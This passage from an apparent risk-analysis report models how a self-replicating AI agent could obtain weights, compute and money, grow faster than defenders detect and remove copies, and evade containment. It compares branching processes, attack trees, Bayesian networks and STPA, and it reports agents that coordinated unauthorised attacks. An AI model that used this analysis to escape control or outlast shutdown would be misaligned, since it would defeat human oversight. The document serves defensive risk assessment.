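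If each copy makes five attempts to replicate, each with a 0.2 probability of success, it produces exactly one new copy on average, and extinction is certain in the long run, however many copies start. With b attempts per copy, the population can survive indefinitely only if the success rate is above 1/b. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) applies this threshold to a coding agent that can start other agents if its requests are approved. When the approval rate is above 1/b, containing the agents requires a fixed limit on the total number of activations, because refusing the remaining requests isn't enough.

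The long run may be too long to help a defender:

| Chance per attempt (illustration) | Average successors | One founder: extinct within ten generations | One founder: ever extinct | Ten founders: extinct within ten generations | Ten founders: ever extinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

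With a success rate of 0.2, ten founders have an 87% chance of still having descendants after ten generations. Ten generations could pass quickly, since the chain in Air and colleagues' experiment produced three in under three hours. A population that is certain to die out eventually could therefore still reach the root goal of operating for three months.

The tree from the running example gives the success rate for each attempt once the upkeep branch is removed, since new copies now replace lost ones. With the values used earlier, the agent gets weights with probability 0.91, compute with probability 0.51 and a working installation with probability 0.8, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.37. A copy that can make three such attempts leaves 1.11 successors on average.

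A defender can bring this average below 1 without blocking every route. Lowering d from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces it to 0.97. Denying either money or takeover reduces it to 0.66, although neither is a blocking set. The two are equal here, but denying money did more in the tree because paying for replacements was more reliable in the upkeep branch than taking over more machines.

These results assume that attempts are independent. Suppose the model is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.4 chance of success per attempt, or weak, with a 0.1 chance. The average is still 0.25, and a line with one founder dies out with probability 0.56, almost the same as before. With ten founders, however, the probability of extinction is 0.50 instead of 0.003, because the founders all share the same model and all ten lines die out if it is weak.

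### Money that buys compute and compute that earns money

In the running example, the agent starts on its developer's machines, so it can look for money before it rents anything. An agent without that starting point needs money to rent a machine and a machine to earn money. If an analyst draws compute beneath money and money beneath compute, the structure function has no unique answer, because the rules allow both nodes to be 1 or both to be 0.

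The same problem occurs in Bayesian attack graphs, which combine a map of possible attacks with probabilities. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) says that the usual versions don't permit cycles, and extends them to graphs with cycles. According to *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2016), several earlier researchers deleted cycles by assuming that an attacker never backtracks. Deleting cycles is harmless if the question is whether an agent can get compute at all, because a route that goes through compute to reach compute includes an unnecessary detour. But it is wrong when modeling growth, because the agent may return with more money than before.

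The 2016 paper instead unrolls the cycles, which removes them but keeps every path. For replication, the analyst can unroll by generation:

- The agent has machines in generation 2 (AND)
  - Rents machines again
  - The agent has money from generation 1 (AND)
    - Earns money on its machines
    - The agent has machines in generation 1 (AND)
      - Rents machines
      - Starts with enough money to rent them

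The loop is now a chain that begins with the starting money, but the analyst must still decide whether earning money is a new leaf in each generation. Suppose the agent has to rent machines three times, and that, as in the running example, it finds money with probability 0.5 and rents machines with probability 0.6. If it needs a new source of money each time, it succeeds with probability (0.5 × 0.6)³ = 0.027. If one source lasts throughout, the probability is 0.5 × 0.6³ = 0.108.

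An unrolled tree gains another layer with every generation, and the analyst has to choose in advance where to stop. A stock-and-flow model avoids this by tracking quantities, such as money and running copies, and how fast they rise and fall. Suppose each copy earns 12 units a week and costs 10 to run, a new copy costs 10 to set up, and defenders shut down 15% of copies each week. If the agent spends all its surplus on new copies, every 100 copies add 20 and lose 15 each week. The population then grows by 5% a week and doubles in about 14 weeks. If earnings fall from 12 to 11, every 100 copies add only 10, and the population shrinks by 5% a week.

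*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that existing tools could be combined into an agent that funds itself. The paper's condition for this is that expected revenue covers operating costs, which is enough for a single copy that nobody shuts down. A population must also pay to replace the copies it loses, so in this example each copy must earn at least 10 + 0.15 × 10 = 11.5 units a week.

### Copies that help one another

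Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use a similar model for agents that take computing resources and start further agents. If N agents work independently, the population changes according to

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

where τ is the length of an attempt, q is now the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of agents added by a success, and μ is the fraction of agents lost during the same time. The population grows if q is above μ/κ. As in the branching process, this threshold doesn't depend on the number of agents.

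Collaboration changes this. Crawley and Tanaka assume that agents search together for ways to get more resources, so a larger group is more likely to succeed. In their example, 16 agents succeed with probability 0.10, and the population needs a probability of 0.20 to grow. Each doubling of the population reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, but above roughly 463 agents the probability of success is high enough for growth. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population decline, even though a large enough population of the same agents would grow.

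The figure of 463 is also illustrative and sensitive to its inputs. If each doubling reduced the chance of failure by 3.4%, the threshold would be about 169. Crawley and Tanaka say that their model doesn't establish whether current populations are near such a threshold. They note that OpenAI has deployed about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16 agents.

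Several assumptions in the model also favour growth. One joint success lets every agent add more, resources never become scarce, and an agent's chance of being shut down doesn't rise with the size of the population. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that a larger population might be easier to detect. If losses rose fast enough with size, the population might never take off, or might stop growing at some level.

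### Replication speed and detection speed

Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models describe an attack against a fixed defence, even though attackers and defenders both adapt, sometimes within a single attack. An analyst can add dates to the nodes or rules for how defenders respond, but each addition requires more estimates. The analyst can instead revise a static model often or simulate the attackers and defenders individually.

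A branching process in continuous time is a simple way to compare the speeds of copying and removal. *Predicting the Impact of Measures Against P2P Networks on the Transient Behaviors* (2010) uses one for file sharing, where people who have a file pass it on or leave. In the same model for agents, the chance that a population started by one agent eventually dies out is the removal rate divided by the copying rate, or 1 if removal is at least as fast as copying. If a copy produces a successor every two days on average and defenders remove it after an average of four, the chance is 0.5. If defenders remove copies after an average of two days, extinction is certain. These probabilities would stay the same if copying and removal were both ten times faster, so a detection time means little without a replication time to compare it with.

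This calculation treats each removal as a separate event. A defender might instead notice one copy, investigate, and then shut down all of them. Suppose the population doubles every two days and each copy has a 5% chance per day of being noticed. If growth is smooth, the average number of copies when somebody first notices one is

1 + growth rate / detection rate = 1 + 0.35 / 0.05 ≈ 8

The population continues to grow while the defender prepares a response:

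| Delay between detection and response (illustration) | Average copies if each has a 5% daily chance of being noticed | Average copies with a 10% daily chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 |
| 4 days | 32 | 18 |
| 10 days | 254 | 143 |

Doubling the chance of detection reduces the number of copies by a little less than half. Shortening the response from ten days to four divides the number of copies by eight. Both figures assume that the defender can find every copy after noticing one. Any copy the defender misses can start the growth again.

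Researchers have studied this race for ordinary computer worms since the Code Red outbreak of 2001. *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (2010) describes models that use a differential equation for the spread across the internet, random variation for the early stages, and a branching process for containment. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* models the time a worm needs to spread widely as proportional to the logarithm of the number of machines. Under that model, a network's size alone gives defenders little extra time, because a worm takes only about twice as long to spread through a million machines as through a thousand.

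### Steps that nobody listed

An omission can bias a tree in either direction. If the analyst misses an alternative under an OR node, the agent has more options than the tree shows, so the tree understates the agent's chance of success and may overstate the lowest cost of succeeding. If the analyst misses a requirement under an AND node, the errors are reversed.

Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that somebody will supply the agent with machines for the full three months, and the analyst left this out of the running tree. Suppose the analyst also forgot an ability that the agent needs and has with probability 0.5.

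| What the analyst left out (illustration) | Actual chance of reaching the root |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.254 |
| A supplier of machines | 0.349 |
| A necessary ability | 0.127 |
| Both | 0.175 |

If the agent has a supplier, preventing both money and takeover no longer stops it, and neither does any other blocking set that works by closing compute or upkeep. Only {d} and {w1, w2} still work. A requirement missing from the tree has the opposite effect, because preventing it alone would stop the agent.

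Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may give lower bounds on risk, because they model only some of the scenarios that could occur. They consider such estimates useful for comparing defences but less suitable for deciding whether a system is safe enough. Even as a lower bound, a tree's estimate is reliable only if the tree omits no requirement and its leaf values are not too high.

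To estimate how many routes a tree is missing, two analysts can draw it separately and compare their lists. If one finds ten ways to obtain compute, the other finds eight, and five appear on both lists, they have found 13 in total. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations. Here the same calculation gives 10 × 8 / 5 = 16, which suggests that about three are still missing. It assumes that the analysts search independently and that every item is equally likely to be found. People with the same training tend to miss the same things, which makes the estimate too low. Using a language model to suggest steps may help, but it can also skew which possibilities people consider, as Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, where they used one to generate scenarios.

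The analyst can also add a leaf labelled "other", as Barrett and Baum did in their fault tree. In the running tree, adding "another source of machines" with a probability between 0 and 0.2 raises the top of the root's range to 0.349. Adding "another requirement" with a probability between 0.5 and 1 lowers the bottom to 0.127. The ranges for these two leaves are guesses, but they show how much the result depends on the list being complete. An "other" leaf also shows which defences rely on the analyst having thought of every alternative, since nobody can prevent a step that nobody has identified.

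The last check is to compare the tree with real events and experiments. For each case, the analyst tries to trace the agent's actions up the tree from the leaves. According to Crawley and Tanaka's summary of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents set up a message board to share vulnerabilities and coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems, a path that their testers had not planned for. When a case doesn't fit, the analyst must find out whether a leaf is missing or the agent started with more access than the tree assumes.

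A single incident can show that a tree is incomplete, but a tree that fits every known incident may still lack the route an agent uses next. Jackson and colleagues observe that the catastrophes these models describe have not happened, and that records of near misses are poor.

### Event trees, bow-ties and Bayesian networks

An event tree starts from an event and branches forwards into its possible outcomes, whereas an attack tree works backwards from a goal. Suppose the first copy of an agent has just started running on an outside machine, a defender has a 0.6 chance of noticing it within a week, and a defender who notices it has a 0.7 chance of shutting it down before it makes another copy. The event tree then has three outcomes: the defender stops the copy in time (0.42), notices it but acts too late (0.18), or doesn't notice it within the week (0.40). The US nuclear regulator's Reactor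 Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system.

A bow-tie diagram joins the two kinds of tree at a central event, with causes on the left, consequences on the right and barriers on both sides. Touzet and colleagues give an example in which humans lose control of a powerful AI agent. The barriers on the left include limits on computing power, and those on the right include an internationally coordinated shutdown. For the running example, the central event could be the first working copy outside the developer's systems. Weights, compute and deployment would go on the left and upkeep on the right. This would separate defences that prevent a copy from those that only keep it from lasting.

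A Bayesian network represents dependence better than an attack tree does. Each node has a table of probabilities, with one row for every combination of the states of the nodes that influence it. AND and OR nodes are special cases in which every probability in the table is 0 or 1. A network can include a common cause, such as whether the agent is strong or weak, and the analyst can revise the probabilities as evidence arrives.

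In the earlier example, the agent was equally likely to be strong or weak, and its average chance of reaching the root was 0.38. A strong agent could rent machines with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.3. If the agent passes a separate renting test, the chance that it is strong rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and its chance of reaching the root in a later attempt rises to 0.55. In an ordinary tree with independent leaves, the test result would change only r.

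The tables can become very large. A node with eight influences, each present or absent, needs 256 rows. Standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops, so an analyst has to unroll the cycle between money and compute here too.

Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on which kind of model suits which AI risk, and they expect the field to need several kinds. A result is more credible if models with different assumptions agree on it, and if they disagree, the analyst can look for the assumption responsible. For example, the running tree and the branching process ranked money and takeover differently because of the upkeep branch.

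### Control loops

All the diagrams above describe events and the links between them, whereas System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety-engineering method, describes who controls what. The analyst identifies the losses to prevent, maps the controllers, their actions and the feedback they receive, and asks how each action could be unsafe. Barrett and colleagues list four possibilities: a controller fails to act when necessary, acts when it shouldn't, acts at the wrong time, or continues for the wrong length of time.

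Carlucci and colleagues applied the method to a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. One of the unsafe actions they found was a shutdown order that arrives after the agent has already done harm. This could happen because the safety team recognised the problem in time but had to follow a slow approval procedure, or because the warning waited in a queue before reaching them. In both cases the people and software work as intended, but the system as a whole is too slow.

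Examples like this support the argument, which both groups made in 2025 and 2026, that methods based on component failures don't fit loss of control. Barrett and colleagues argue that traditional methods work best when a fault can be traced to a broken part and the system doesn't learn or adapt. Carlucci and colleagues reject fault trees, event trees and bow-ties because these methods can miss dangerous interactions and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They also consider numerical models premature because there is no established way to divide loss of control into measurable steps, no catastrophic case to learn from, and no mature test of whether agents are inclined to cause one.

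The argument is weaker for replication than for gradual loss of control. If a company slowly stops checking its agents' work, no single event marks the change, but a first working copy on an outside machine is a definite event. The leaves of an attack tree are also deliberate actions, not broken parts, so nothing has to fail for the agent to reach the root. Carlucci and colleagues also used a method that studies how normal variations in people's work combine. That method assumes nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the controls, so an attack tree is more suitable for an agent that is trying to. But the point about timing still applies, since a leaf that either succeeds or fails can't represent a shutdown order that would work on Monday but not by Friday.

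STPA alone doesn't give the cost or probability of a route. Touzet and colleagues, who recommend adapting STPA and other methods for AI, argue that scenarios without estimates cannot support real decisions about trade-offs. Carlucci and colleagues don't rank the hazards they found, because the necessary data isn't public and any estimates would look more reliable than they were. A defender with a limited budget would still have to choose which hazards to address. STPA can also miss routes. Barrett and colleagues say that no hazard analysis can guarantee finding every path to loss of control, and their own study leaves out systems with several AI agents, so it would not cover a population of copies.

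An analyst can use results from one approach in the other. If STPA shows that a shutdown order takes ten days to pass through a company, the analyst can put that delay into the growth calculation.
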